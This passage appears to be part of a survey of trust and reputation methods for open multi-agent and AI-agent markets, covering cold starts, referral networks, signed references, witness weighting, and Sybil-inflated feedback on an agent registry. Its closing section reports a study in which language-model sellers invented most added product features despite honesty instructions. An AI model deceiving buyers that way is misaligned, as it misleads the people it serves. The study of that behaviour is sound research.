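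Experiments on film recommendations give the assumption some support. Pitsilis and Knapskog inferred trust between users of the MovieLens site from how similarly they rated films, and let each user draw on friends of friends. They report better results than a standard recommender gave using only direct similarity, including for new users. However, the method linked two users only if they had at least ten films in common, so it helped users with short records but not those with none. Misplaced trust also does much less harm in film recommendation than in trade, where a seller may keep the money without delivering the goods.

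No large networks of interacting agents existed in 2009, so Hang and colleagues instead tested their operators on a film-lovers' site and a network of people who vouch for each other's encryption keys. In both, they removed a known trust rating and tried to recover it from the surrounding paths. Neither data set separates trust in a person's work from trust in their recommendations, so this test cannot show how much the distinction matters.

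### Without a path there is no inference

Even if trust passed perfectly from agent to agent, a newcomer without ties would gain nothing. The methods fail in slightly different ways:

| Method | What links trustor and trustee | Result if there is no link |
|---|---|---|
| Referral search | A chain of referrals ending in a witness | No reports, and uncertainty stays at 1 |
| Concatenation and aggregation | One or more paths carrying counts | Zero counts, so the score is the base rate |
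| Regret's neighbourhood reputation | The trustee's partners, if the trustor knows them | No estimate |
| EigenTrust | Good downloads traceable to a pre-trusted peer | A score of zero |

Regret uses a sociogram to choose witnesses and find the trustee's partners. In a testbed with no social network, it can use only direct experience, so it judges strangers no better than a model without social components.

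In the referral model, belief and disbelief in a newcomer are both zero, so the difference between them is zero, and any trustor with a threshold above zero excludes the newcomer. Yu and Singh observe that a trustor with a threshold of exactly zero may cooperate with it. That trustor, however, will cooperate with every newcomer, honest or not. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* (Yu and Singh, 2002), the journal version of their work, leaves newcomers to build their reputations in other ways, such as by advertising or obtaining endorsements from established agents.

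An established agent can also lose its links. In one of Yu and Singh's simulations, an agent behaved well until it had a high reputation, then answered only a quarter of the requests it could have met. In a community of 20 agents, its reputation fell to around −0.5. In a community of 100, it returned to zero, the same as a newcomer's, because the other agents had replaced it with better neighbours and no longer kept a record of its behaviour.

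### Selling newcomers a first link

A system can give a link to a newcomer that has none. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) does this for markets in which AI agents choose and pay their own suppliers. Each link in its network has a capacity, which is the amount of money one agent is prepared to risk on another. The protocol lets a buyer pay a provider only if paths between them have enough spare capacity for the whole amount.

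Suppose a buyer pays 5 units to a provider through one intermediary. The protocol transfers the money and reserves 5 units of capacity on each arrow so that no other payment can use them. Positive feedback from the buyer frees the reserved capacity and adds a direct arrow of 5 from buyer to provider. Negative feedback destroys the reserved capacity. If the buyer gives neutral feedback or stays silent past a deadline, the protocol frees the capacity and adds no new arrow.

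The first arrows come from trusted roots, agents that the designers assume to be honest. A new provider pays a non-refundable fee, and a root gives it an arrow with a capacity equal to the fee. A provider that pays 10 units can take payments of up to 10 units at a time from buyers that reach it through the root. A new buyer needs no arrow of its own for its first purchase, as long as the provider has enough capacity from a root.

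The main security argument is easiest to see by drawing a line around all the dishonest agents. Any path from an honest buyer to a dishonest provider must cross the line and uses up capacity where it does. The money honest buyers have at risk at any moment therefore cannot exceed the total capacity of the arrows that cross the line. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two such arrows have a capacity of 10 each, so honest buyers can lose at most 20. The cheat can add any number of Sybil identities and give them arrows of 1,000 to one another, but these all lie inside the line. Only an honest agent or a root can add an arrow that crosses it.

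Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, on a network built from real Ethereum transactions and on an artificial one. They compared AgentValve with two simple rules that let a provider receive more money as its total positive feedback grows. Under these rules, 10,000 identities put 10,000 times as much money at risk as one identity did. Under AgentValve, the amount did not change with the number of identities. This result follows from the proof, so the test mainly confirms that the software behaves as proved. The two simple rules were also easy to beat because they have no upper limit.

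The bound applies at any one moment and does not limit losses over time. Suppose a cheat pays a fee of 10 and then provides an honest service for 10. The satisfied buyer's feedback adds a second arrow of 10, so the cheat can now take 20 although it paid for only 10. An honest provider grows in the same way, so the protocol cannot distinguish them until the cheating starts. If a buyer does not notice a bad service before the deadline, the protocol restores the capacity and the cheat can use it again.

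The protection also causes some honest agents' payments to be refused. The Ethereum network had 1,055 agents and only 1,628 arrows. Out of 100 sample payments, 44 were too large for the network to carry by any route, and even the most generous limits on the length and number of paths let only 50 through. On an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six arrows each, the same limits let every payment through. The protocol is thus least useful in a young market, where agents have the fewest records to go on. It is also expensive for small purchases, since processing a common payment cost about 4 to 21 cents, while Ramji and colleagues found that the median payment on x402 was one cent.

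### Letting payments serve as links

Anduin, the rating method Ramji and colleagues built for x402, uses past payments as links, so it needs no trusted roots or feedback. Each route runs from the buyer to a provider it already pays, then to another customer of that provider, and finally to the new provider. The amounts paid set the capacity of each step, and the new provider's rating is the total that can flow to it from the buyer along all such routes.

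When a cheat has its Sybil buyers pay its own provider, it loses little more than the transaction fees, because it keeps the money. But to connect these buyers to a real customer, it has to pay providers that the customer already uses, and it does not get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that the cheat's rating, in dollars, can never exceed what it has paid those providers, however many identities it creates. The proof assumes that the cheat controls none of the customer's existing providers and that no honest co-user has ever paid the cheat, so it does not cover a cheat that has attracted a few real customers.

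The strictest version of the rating was a poor guide. Suppose a buyer has paid a known provider 4 dollars. One co-user has paid 8 dollars to that provider and 8 to a new one, and another has paid 1 dollar to each. The buyer's 4 dollars caps the new provider's rating at 4. Many other providers reach the same cap, and 78 percent of buyers had ties in their rankings. A looser version multiplies the cap by the number of co-users who support the new provider, here two, which raises the rating to 8.

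Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on the 813 buyers that later paid a new provider. The average buyer had 381 candidates, counting only providers that at least two buyers had already paid. The looser version gave first place to the buyer's actual choice for 23.6 percent of buyers. A plain count of co-users did almost as well, at 23.2 percent, but was far easier to manipulate. Reaching first place for all 813 buyers would cost a cheat 358 dollars under the plain count and 8,259 dollars under Anduin, about a fifth of what these buyers had spent in total. Targeting one rich buyer is much cheaper. Reaching the top of the biggest spender's list would take 291 dollars, though that buyer had spent 12,612 dollars. The test also measures only whether a rating predicts the buyer's next choice, which may be a bad one.

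Anduin still leaves new buyers and new providers without ratings until a first payment links them to the rest of the network. For a buyer's first purchase, Ramji and colleagues suggest a curated list of approved providers, which amounts to a trusted root. They suggest no equivalent for a new provider, so its first buyer has to pay it without seeing a rating. In both systems the network only passes existing trust between agents, so the initial trust has to come from an assumption about whom to trust or from a payment that somebody risked.

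## References that an agent carries with it

The network methods leave the trustor to look for evidence about a trustee. A trustee that has already done good work can save it the trouble by collecting ratings from its partners and showing them to new ones, much as a job applicant brings references. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, call this certified reputation. It is one of four sources of evidence in their trust model, FIRE, and works as follows:

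1. After each job, the trustee asks its partner for a signed rating.
2. It stores the ratings it likes and discards the rest.
3. A new trustor that is interested in the service asks for references.
4. The trustee sends them, and the trustor checks the signatures and calculates a score.

The digital signature shows who issued a rating and reveals any later change to it. Only the trustor and the trustee take part in the last two steps, so a trustor that knows nobody can still use references. References also mean less work for third parties, because a referee, the agent that gives a reference, writes its rating once, while a witness may have to answer questions about the same trustee many times. Huynh and colleagues suggest making the writing of this rating a standard term of every contract.

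However, the trustee sees what each referee thinks of it. Huynh (2006), in *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, notes that the trustee may retaliate for a bad reference and can throw it away. A dissatisfied partner therefore takes a risk by writing a bad reference and probably warns nobody.

### How FIRE calculates trust

FIRE's ratings run from −1 to +1, and each concerns one aspect of a service, such as quality or honesty. They come from the trustor's own experience, from witnesses and from references. The fourth source is a set of rules, written by the trustor's owner, that assign a level of trust to roles. For each source, FIRE takes a weighted mean:

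trust = sum of (weight × rating) / sum of weights

For everything except the rules, the weight depends on the rating's age:

weight = e^(−age/λ)

Huynh and colleagues chose λ so that a rating loses half its weight every five rounds of their simulation. FIRE also gives each trust value a reliability between 0 and 1, which is the product of two terms:

- rating reliability = 1 − e^(−γ × sum of weights)
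- deviation reliability = 1 − ½ × (weighted average distance of the ratings from the trust value)

The first term grows with the amount of recent evidence. With the default γ of ln 2, one fresh rating gives 0.5 and two give 0.75. The second term falls when the ratings disagree, though never below 0.5.

Suppose a trustee shows a fresh reference of 0.8, one of 0.6 from five rounds ago and one of 0.4 from ten rounds ago. The references have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the trust value is 1.2/1.75, or 0.69. The rating reliability is 0.70 and the deviation reliability is 0.93, which gives an overall reliability of 0.66.

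To combine the four sources, FIRE takes another weighted mean, in which the weight of each source is its reliability multiplied by a fixed coefficient:

| Source | Coefficient | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Own experience | 2.0 | The trustor made the ratings itself, in its own circumstances |
| Rules about roles | 2.0 | They hold the owner's knowledge of the setting |
| Witnesses | 1.0 | Even an honest witness may have received a different quality of service |
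| References | 0.5 | They are second-hand, and the trustee picks the flattering ones |

If the trustor in the example has one disappointing deal of its own and rates it −0.5, that rating has a reliability of 0.5 and a weight of 2.0 × 0.5 = 1. The three references together have a weight of 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.33. The combined trust value is −0.21, so one bad experience outweighs three good references.

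The low coefficient does not protect a trustor that has only references. With a single source, the coefficient cancels out of the numerator and denominator, so the trust value is 0.69 whatever the coefficient is. When FIRE chooses among rated providers, it compares only trust values. It does not use the overall reliability it reports, which is low here (about 0.06) because the other three sources are missing. A trustor in a cold start, which needs references most, therefore relies on them without discounting them.

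### The simulation

Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 providers of one service. Each purchase gave the consumer a utility between −10 and 10. Ten providers were good, averaging between 5 and 10; 40 were ordinary, averaging between 0 and 5; 45 were bad, averaging between −10 and 0; and 5 were intermittent, with quality that varied at random. Consumers chose among nearby providers, and the service got worse beyond a certain distance.

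One group of 500 consumers used their own experience and witnesses. Another group of 500 also used references. Both groups sometimes tried providers they could not rate. The table shows the average utility of each group's first purchases:

| Purchase | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without references | −0.50 | −0.39 | −0.35 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 2.57 |
| With references | 0.71 | 2.08 | 2.94 | 4.38 | 5.02 | 5.89 |

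Consumers with references came close to their long-run average of about 6 within eight purchases. Consumers that relied on their own experience alone needed more than 100 purchases to do reasonably well, and even then they did worse than consumers with references did after five. A simulation in which consumers combined their own experience with references also ran about 15 times faster than one in which they combined it with witness reports, because consumers didn't have to search for witnesses.

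The advantage is less certain at the first purchase than at later ones. In another experiment with the same mix of providers, FIRE's consumers averaged −0.16 on their first purchase instead of 0.71, but a similar 5.53 on their tenth. That experiment compared FIRE with SPORAS, a central service that collects every consumer's ratings. SPORAS users averaged only 3.62 on their tenth purchase, although SPORAS used about five times as many ratings per decision after ten rounds. Huynh and colleagues explain that SPORAS treats all ratings equally, including those from consumers at very different distances from the provider, while FIRE gives more weight to a consumer's own experience.

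The market as a whole also had a cold start. Each consumer had a fixed probability, between 0.25 and 1, of buying in any given round. If these probabilities were spread evenly, about five in eight consumers bought in the first round, presumably before any provider had a reference. The first references therefore came from consumers that had chosen providers without seeing any references. After that, references must have built up quickly, because the 500 consumers made about three purchases per provider per round.

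All agents in these experiments were honest, an assumption that Huynh and colleagues call unrealistic for an open system. In a later thesis, Huynh drops this assumption and has trustors rate the referees too.

### Ten perfect references from an unreliable agent

Even if every reference is honest, a provider can mislead by choosing which ones to show. Suppose it has done 20 jobs and succeeded in half of them. It can show ten perfect references and hide the ten failures. FIRE then gives it a trust value of +1, the highest possible, although its full record would average about zero. The beta model would score it at 11/12 from those ten references, instead of 1/2 from the full record.

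Hiding the failures also makes the estimate look more reliable, because FIRE gives a higher reliability score when ratings agree. If the provider did one job per round, alternating between success and failure and succeeding in the current round, the reliability would be 0.50 for the full record and 0.93 for the ten references.

Huynh and colleagues recognise that a rational agent will present only its best ratings, so its references probably overstate its performance. They answer that references still reveal part of what the agent can do, which is better than nothing. This is true, but ten perfect references show only that the agent has done at least ten jobs well. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten needs about 11 jobs to collect them, and one that succeeds once in ten needs about 100, so a bad provider that has done many jobs can look as good as a careful one that has done fewer.

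The simulation was a mild test of this problem because most providers were fairly consistent. With the simulation's standard deviation of 2, the best of ten jobs by a bad provider that averages −5 would typically give a utility of about −2, so even its best reference would put customers off. Selecting references helps an intermittent provider much more. If its results are spread evenly between −5 and 5, they average zero, but the best five of ten average about 2.3, close to the true average of a middling ordinary provider. Only five of the 100 providers were intermittent.

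A trustor could correct for the selection if it knew how many jobs the trustee had done. On x402, for example, it could compare the number of references with the number of payments on the public ledger. *Bootstrapping Trust Evaluation Using a Trust Certificate Model* (Almoaber, 2015) describes RCertPX, a protocol for peer-to-peer networks in which the latest customer signs the provider's whole collection of ratings, not just the rating it gave. A new customer then contacts that signer, or an earlier one if the latest is offline, to check that the collection is current and that the provider has not dropped a bad rating. This makes selection harder, but the trustor again depends on reaching a third party, and a provider and its raters can still agree on false ratings.

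### New trustors and new trustees

References work best for a new trustor facing an established trustee, which has had partners and can bring their ratings.

A trustee that has just joined has no past partners to ask for references. Huynh and colleagues concede in a footnote that FIRE cannot produce a trust value for such a provider. References may make its position worse, since trustors can rank its established competitors sooner and have less need to try an unknown one. In one experiment, up to 2 percent of the providers changed every round, and FIRE's consumers still averaged about 6. The consumers evidently coped well with turnover, but the experiment did not measure whether the new providers found work.

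A trustor cannot safely treat missing references as a bad sign either, since an honest newcomer has none to show.

### Evidence from outside the market

An agent that is new to one market may have worked in another. Yu and Singh point out that most reputation systems cover a single market site, although relevant information about a party may come from several sites or from dealings outside any of them. References work well here because the agent holds them and can take them to a new market. The new trustor only has to be able to check the signatures and confirm that the agent is the one the ratings describe.

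Such references are more useful when the agent's past work is similar to the new work. FIRE's simulation includes only one service because Huynh and colleagues assume that a provider's performance in one service, such as news, is generally independent of its performance in another, such as banking. If they are right, references for one service don't help predict performance in the other. They are more informative when an agent offers the same service in a new place. An agent can also choose not to share its record, so agents with poor records elsewhere will look like newcomers.

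An agent can hold certificates of its role or origin before its first job. In a system by Mass and Shehory, a certificate might state that IBM developed the agent or that a bank recognises it as a stockbroker. The trustor uses its own rules to place the agent in a role with a preset level of trust. Huynh and colleagues object that proof of identity does not show whether an agent will perform reliably. Yet they suggest a similar solution for new providers, which could join a scheme that guarantees its members' quality, as a car dealer becomes a manufacturer's "authorised dealer". The certificate helps only if the trustor knows the scheme and has reason to believe that its members perform well.

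Michael Maximilien and Munindar Singh proposed endorsements, in which an established party certifies that it trusts and prefers a service. According to Almoaber, this lets customers choose new services despite their lack of history. Huynh and colleagues find endorsements too vague, because a trustor cannot learn from them what performance to expect. They also object that a provider may serve its endorser better than it serves others. These are fair objections when ratings exist, but a newcomer has none, and even a vague endorsement distinguishes it from other newcomers. To have a basis for its judgement, though, the endorser must have tried the service or have other knowledge of the provider or its owner.

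### The trust certificate

Almoaber, at the University of Ottawa, combined references and role certificates in a single document, the trust certificate. The first part identifies the owner by name and public key. The second lists the owner's roles, each with the issuer's signature and an expiry date. The last holds signed and dated ratings from past customers. A provider that has never worked has no ratings to include but can still present a role.

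The trustor scores the roles and the ratings separately, each from −1 to 1, and weights them equally at first. As it gains experience with the provider, the trustor's own record gradually replaces both. It scores the ratings by taking their mean, weighted by recency as in FIRE, and multiplying it by a confidence factor that grows with the number of ratings. In the simulations, this factor reached its maximum of 1 at five ratings, so three perfect ratings scored 0.6 and five scored 1.

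The score for roles works the same way, except that the weights reflect how strongly the trustor believes in each role. In Almoaber's example, a provider with two roles has a mean of 0.46. A second provider has the same two roles and a third that the trustor values less, which lowers its mean to 0.42. Multiplying the means by the confidence factors, 0.4 and 0.6, reverses the order, so the first provider scores 0.18 and the second 0.25. An agent can therefore raise its score by collecting roles, including ones the trustor thinks little of.

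The recency weights cancel out if all the ratings a provider shows are equal. Five perfect ratings give a mean of 1 whether they are from yesterday or from long ago, and the confidence factor counts ratings regardless of age. The weights therefore don't always force providers to show recent ratings to be trusted, which is how Almoaber expects them to deal with hidden failures. In FIRE, old references at least lower the reliability.

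Almoaber compared the certificate with random choice in a simulation of 500 consumers and 100 providers, half of them good and half bad. Consumers that used certificates had a good outcome every time, while those that chose at random had one about 60 percent of the time. When 80 percent of the providers were bad, consumers that used certificates still had a good outcome nearly every time, while those that chose at random had one no more than 35 percent of the time. These results are weak evidence of how certificates would fare against cheats, because Almoaber assumed honest reporting and gave the bad providers that had certificates only negative ratings, which made them easy to spot.

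Two further experiments tested how providers fared. In the first, only half the providers in a new market had certificates, and consumers chose certificate holders between 93 and 98 percent of the time. A provider without a certificate had almost no chance of being chosen, however good it was. In the second, Almoaber let a market run for 500 interactions and then added new providers. Consumers chose the good newcomers about 35 percent of the time, though only 10 percent in some runs, and almost never chose the bad ones.

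Many of the new providers in that experiment probably already had ratings, because the simulation gave each provider a random number of roles and ratings, from none to five of each. The 35 percent is therefore better evidence about agents that bring a record from elsewhere than about agents that have never worked. Almoaber also acknowledges that the model cannot detect agents that collude to obtain more roles and ratings. A signature proves who issued a reference, but a new trustor often knows no more about the referee than about the trustee.

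## Reports from witnesses who are themselves unknown

A report can replace missing evidence about a trustee only if the trustor has some evidence about the witness, because otherwise the trustor is relying on another unknown agent. The beta model adds witnesses' counts to the trustor's own, which assumes that the witnesses are honest.

Self-interested agents often have reasons to lie. Jurca and Faltings point out in *Towards Incentive-Compatible Reputation Management* that a truthful report helps the reporter's competitors. Praising another agent lowers the reporter's relative standing, and false criticism raises it. A trustee's friends have the opposite motive and exaggerate its merits.

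The risk of false reports is greatest when the trustee is new. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) observe in *TRAVOS* that when nobody has dealt with a trustee, honest agents have nothing to report, so the only agents that will offer an opinion on it are those with an incentive to lie.

### Outvoting the liars

A trustor that knows nothing about any individual witness can still rely on the majority of their reports if it knows roughly how many witnesses lie. Sen and Sajja (2002), in *Robustness of Reputation-based Trust*, calculate how many witnesses it should ask. They assume that liars always say the opposite of what they believe and that fewer than half of the agents are liars. The trustor picks witnesses at random and asks just enough to make an honest majority as likely as it wants. If 10 of 40 agents lie, asking five witnesses gives a 91 percent chance of an honest majority, and asking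 nine gives 97 percent.

In their simulation of 40 agents with a 95 percent target, performance held steady until about 16 agents were liars, but it fell when trustors underestimated the number of liars. The method needs no history with any witness, so a newly arrived trustor can use it immediately. But someone has to supply the share of liars, and that share means little if one party can create unlimited identities.

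### Checking reports against outcomes

TRAVOS, the trust model of Teacy and colleagues, judges each witness by how well its earlier reports matched what the trustor later experienced. Suppose a witness reports eight good and two bad dealings with a stranger. The trustor discounts the report as follows:

1. It converts the report to a beta score, 9/12 = 0.75, and notes which fifth of the scale this falls in. Here it is the range from 0.6 to 0.8.
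2. It looks up earlier occasions when the witness gave a score in the same range, about any trustee, and the trustor then dealt with that trustee. Suppose there were ten such dealings and seven went well.
3. It draws the beta curve for seven successes and three failures. The share of the area under the curve that lies between 0.6 and 0.8 is the witness's accuracy, here 0.54.
4. It moves the report's average towards 0.5, the average of a flat curve: 0.5 + 0.54 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.64. It moves the standard deviation, which measures the width of the curve, towards that of a flat curve in the same way, from 0.12 to 0.20.
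5. It works out which counts would produce a curve with this average and width. They are 2.15 good and 0.81 bad outcomes, and the trustor adds these to its other evidence.

The table shows how the same report fares when it comes from witnesses with different histories:

| Earlier dealings after similar reports | Accuracy | Good outcomes counted | Bad outcomes counted | Score from this report alone |
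|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 went well | 0.97 | 7.3 | 1.9 | 0.74 |
| 7 of 10 went well | 0.54 | 2.15 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| None (witness never used) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| 1 of 10 went well | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

A witness that the trustor has never used gets an accuracy of 0.2. The scale is divided into five equal ranges, and the witness's curve is still flat, so a fifth of the area under it lies in each range. With ten ranges, the figure would be 0.1. Like the base rate for an unknown trustee, this default carries no information about the witness.

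The default is cautious, but it does not stop a cheat with many identities. If an unused witness claims a huge number of good outcomes and no bad ones, TRAVOS counts the report as 1.1 good outcomes and 0.4 bad. That one report gives the stranger a score of 0.60, higher than the 0.583 of an incumbent with six good outcomes and four bad. A hundred such witnesses raise the score to 0.73. Adding more can barely raise it further, because each report adds some bad outcomes along with the good.

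Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 providers and 20 witnesses. Lying witnesses reported the opposite of the truth, so a provider that succeeded 90 percent of the time appeared to succeed 10 percent of the time. TRAVOS estimated the providers more accurately than a trustor that assumed every provider succeeded half the time when half the witnesses lied, but less accurately when all of them lied. In both cases it did at least as well as an extension of the beta reputation system that discards reports far from the average, and its lead grew as the trustor gained experience with the witnesses.

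A new trustor has none of that experience and needs time to build it up. When half the witnesses lied and the trustor had ten past interactions with each, a trustor that combined reports with its own record was temporarily less accurate than one that ignored the reports. The problem disappeared with twenty interactions per witness.

If a witness falsely calls a good provider bad, the trustor will probably avoid that provider and never discover the lie. This problem did not arise in the simulation because Teacy and colleagues filled in the interaction histories directly instead of letting trustors choose their partners.

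### Believing witnesses until they are wrong

Yu and Singh start from the opposite assumption. Each trustor gives every witness a weight, initially 1, so it fully believes a witness it has never used. It uses the weight to discount the witness's report, in the same way as Jøsang's discounting operation. After dealing with the trustee, it multiplies the weight by

1 − ½ × |probability implied by the witness's report − trustor's own rating|

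If a witness's report implies a probability of 0.9 and the trustor rates the trustee at 0.1, the witness's weight falls to 0.6. After five such errors, it is about 0.08. This weighting method is a version of the weighted majority algorithm, a standard method for learning which of several advisers to follow. In this version, weights can never rise, so a witness cannot recover from early mistakes.

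Of the 100 agents in Yu and Singh's simulation, ten reported the opposite of their true ratings, ten exaggerated upwards and ten downwards. The trustors' average prediction error started at about 0.3 and fell below 0.05 after 8,000 rounds. Learning which witnesses to believe mattered more than finding more of them. After 5,000 rounds, the average weight given to the witnesses that inverted their ratings had fallen from 1 to about 0.2.

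One agent made a query in each round, so each agent made only about 80 queries over the 8,000 rounds, and the population never changed. In an open system, a liar whose weight had fallen to 0.2 could take a new name and start again at 1. With TRAVOS, the liar would start again at an accuracy of 0.2, but so would an honest new witness.

### Paying for honest reports

Jurca and Faltings try to make honesty profitable, so that the trustor does not have to detect lies. In their scheme, broker agents buy and sell reports. An agent buys a possible partner's reputation from a broker, deals with the partner, and then offers the brokers a report of "cooperated" or "cheated". The brokers pay only if the next agent to report on the same partner submits the same report.

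Suppose the partner cooperates 90 percent of the time and the next reporter is honest. The probability that two dealings in a row have the same outcome is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An honest report therefore matches the next one and earns the payment 82 percent of the time, while a false report earns it 18 percent of the time. The brokers set the price of reputation information at the average payment they make for reports, so honest agents roughly break even and liars gradually lose money. In a simulation with 10,000 agents, 1 percent of them liars, the liars ended up poorer than the honest agents.

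However, an agent that always reports "cooperated" would earn the payment 90 percent of the time, more often than an honest one. An agent that has just been cheated does better by hiding it, because the next reporter will probably have a good experience. Jurca and Faltings avoid this problem by assuming that the partner will behave next time as it did this time.

The scheme also works only if most agents already report truthfully. If everyone else reports the opposite of what happened, an agent earns more by doing the same. Jurca and Faltings assume an honest majority and leave the problem of starting the system for later work. They show that if half of all reporters invert their reports, every agent's reputation tends towards 0.5 and becomes useless. The payment also depends on a second report about the same partner, which may never come if nobody else hires a newcomer.

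### An open registry of feedback

The largest real test of reports from unknown witnesses is ERC-8004, the public system for AI agents that Xiong and colleagues measured on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. It launched in early 2026 and has three parts:

- The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file describing its services.
- The reputation registry stores feedback. Each record contains a number and up to two labels saying what the number measures, and it can link to a file with further evidence.
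- The validation registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had put it into operation on these blockchains by the end of the study.

Anyone except an agent's owner or operator can post feedback on it. They need no stake, no registration and no proof that they have ever used the agent. By May 13, 2026, the registries held 173,473 agents and 155,300 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
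|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one record (US cents) | 5.5 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

At these prices, it is easy to buy a reputation. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and a single record can hold almost any number. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and one more record of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would stop this attack but not rating inflation. The median agent would need one more perfect rating to bring its average to 90. On Base, that rating would cost about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent with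 identifiable income had received 70 cents in payments.

Even honest feedback would be hard to use. Reviewers post ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and dollar revenues in the same field, and sometimes use different scales under the same label. Among 159 agents with feedback on both BSC and Base, the scores on the two blockchains had almost no correlation (0.05).

The ERC-8004 specification warns that a plain average over all reviewers is open to Sybil attacks, so its summary function requires the caller to list the reviewers whose feedback should count. A new trustor has no such list, and Xiong and colleagues found that the services expected to rate the reviewers did not yet exist.

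### How the study flagged reviewers

A new blockchain account usually needs some currency to pay transaction fees, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues traced the first such payment to each reviewer's account, then the first payment to the sender's account, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose payments led back to a common source and flagged them as coordinated.

This method can flag innocent people. Customers of the same cryptocurrency exchange may all receive their first funds from one of its accounts without having any other connection. Xiong and colleagues exclude funding from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, but they describe no such exception for exchanges or other platforms that pay many users from an ordinary account. Common funding also does not prove dishonesty, since a company might test thousands of agents from its own accounts and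 publish accurate results.

The method can also miss cheats who fund each account from a different source. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 reviewer accounts, each of which gave perfect scores to ten agents. All but one of the accounts then became inactive. Excluding smart contracts hides the link between these accounts, which Xiong and colleagues found only by separately tracing who had operated the contract.

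The reviewers' behaviour supports the claim that they coordinated. On the BSC blockchain, one source funded 20 reviewers, who wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents. These records made up roughly three quarters of all feedback on BSC, and nearly three quarters of them had a score of exactly 70.

The evidence that coordinated reviewers were inflating scores is weaker and comes mainly from Ethereum. There, the flagged feedback had raised the median score by 11 points among agents that still had other feedback after its removal, and by 15.9 points among those offering a service. On BSC it had lowered the median by 9.1 points, and on Base it had made almost no difference. Flagged reviewers on Base had also rated nearly all of the rated agents that had no registration file. This looks more like software rating everything in the registry than like a campaign for particular sellers, but the ratings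 are equally useless to a trustor.

Between 98.7 and 100 percent of the records, depending on the blockchain, included neither proof of payment nor a link to a completed task, a finding that does not depend on tracing funds. On Base, 93.8 percent of reviewers had never made the kind of payment that x402 uses. Some may have paid in another way or used a free service, but a trustor cannot tell from the registry.

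### Requiring proof of payment

Feedback could be limited to paying customers, but the ERC-8004 registry does not check the proof of payment that reviewers can optionally include. On Base, reviewers claimed such proof in 770 records, and 92.6 percent of those records came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among records with no evidence.

Most of these claims pointed to real payments, but nearly all of the payments went to a single escrow account, which holds money for many sellers until they finish their jobs. The blockchain does not show which agent each of these payments was for. Xiong and colleagues argue that the protocol should confirm that the reviewer paid the rated agent's own account before posting feedback.

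Even that check would not stop a cheat from buying its own service under another name, so Xiong and colleagues also propose making influence more expensive. Reviewers could put up a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes their feedback, or their feedback could count in proportion to the amount they paid. The protocol could also limit the total influence of all accounts that share a source of funds. AgentValve instead limits how much money buyers can have at risk. Xiong and colleagues did not test their proposals, and they left the effect on new agents to later research.

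### Recording how strictly someone checked the work

A customer who has paid may still be a poor judge of the work. The buyer of a security audit, for example, may not know what the auditor missed. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose in *AgentReputation* that each record should state the method used to check the work and how hard that method is to fool. A set of automated tests ranks above an automated scan, and a review by an expert who actively looks for faults ranks above both. Each agent has a separate record for each type of task, and stricter and more recent checks count for more.

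In AgentReputation's example, one agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92 percent success rate, but only ten security audits, all checked by automated scanners. A newer agent has completed 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits, and experts reviewed the audits and found 85 percent successful. A customer needs an audit of software that controls 10 million dollars. A single score would favour the first agent, while AgentReputation favours the second.

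Chishti and colleagues have not tested their design. It moves the problem from the customer to the verifier, the agent or person that checks the work, who can collude with the agent being checked. They suggest assigning verifiers at random and cross-checking important results. Keeping separate records for each type of work also makes cold starts more common, because an agent with 500 debugging jobs still counts as a newcomer when it first offers security audits. For newcomers, they mention deposits, restricted first jobs and demonstration tasks, but leave the right balance open.

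### Penalties without knowing the truth

A market operator can punish dishonest sellers even when it cannot check their claims. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied simulated markets in which language models wrote product listings and competed for buyers. Instructions to be honest did little under competitive pressure. Across several models, 63 to 80 percent of the features that sellers added to their listings were still invented.

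The operator sees only complaints, which are an imperfect guide. Some misled buyers never complain, and in the simulation about 5 percent of satisfied buyers complained by mistake. The rule that Yang and colleagues designed, called CARP, lowers a seller's reputation after each round by

penalty = c × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 0.075)

where reputation runs from 0 to 1 and c sets the overall severity. If the complaint rate is 7.5 percent or less, there is no penalty, so honest sellers do not suffer for mistaken complaints. The factor 3.6 makes the penalty harsher for sellers with a high reputation, because buyers check their claims less carefully and complain less often when misled. At a complaint rate of 17.5 percent, a seller with a reputation of 1 loses 0.46c, while one with a reputation of 0.25 loses 0.19c.

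Yang and colleagues compared CARP with other rules in markets of 30 sellers, using four older language models. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, 96 percent under a rule based on the beta reputation system, and 91 percent under a strong fixed penalty. For all four models, CARP also had the lowest combined total of misled buyers and sales lost by honest sellers.

But the penalty alone barely changed how often the models lied. They lied less only when Yang and colleagues also gave sellers whose reputation had fallen a note telling them to reverse their latest change. When the note stayed in place for later rounds, the share of invented features fell by 57 to 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most and by 17 to 34 points for the other two. Sellers that received an equally long but uninformative note at the same moments did not improve. In an open system, a market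 operator can impose the penalty but cannot insert notes into agents that belong to other people. The penalty could still protect buyers somewhat, because sellers with a low reputation make fewer sales.

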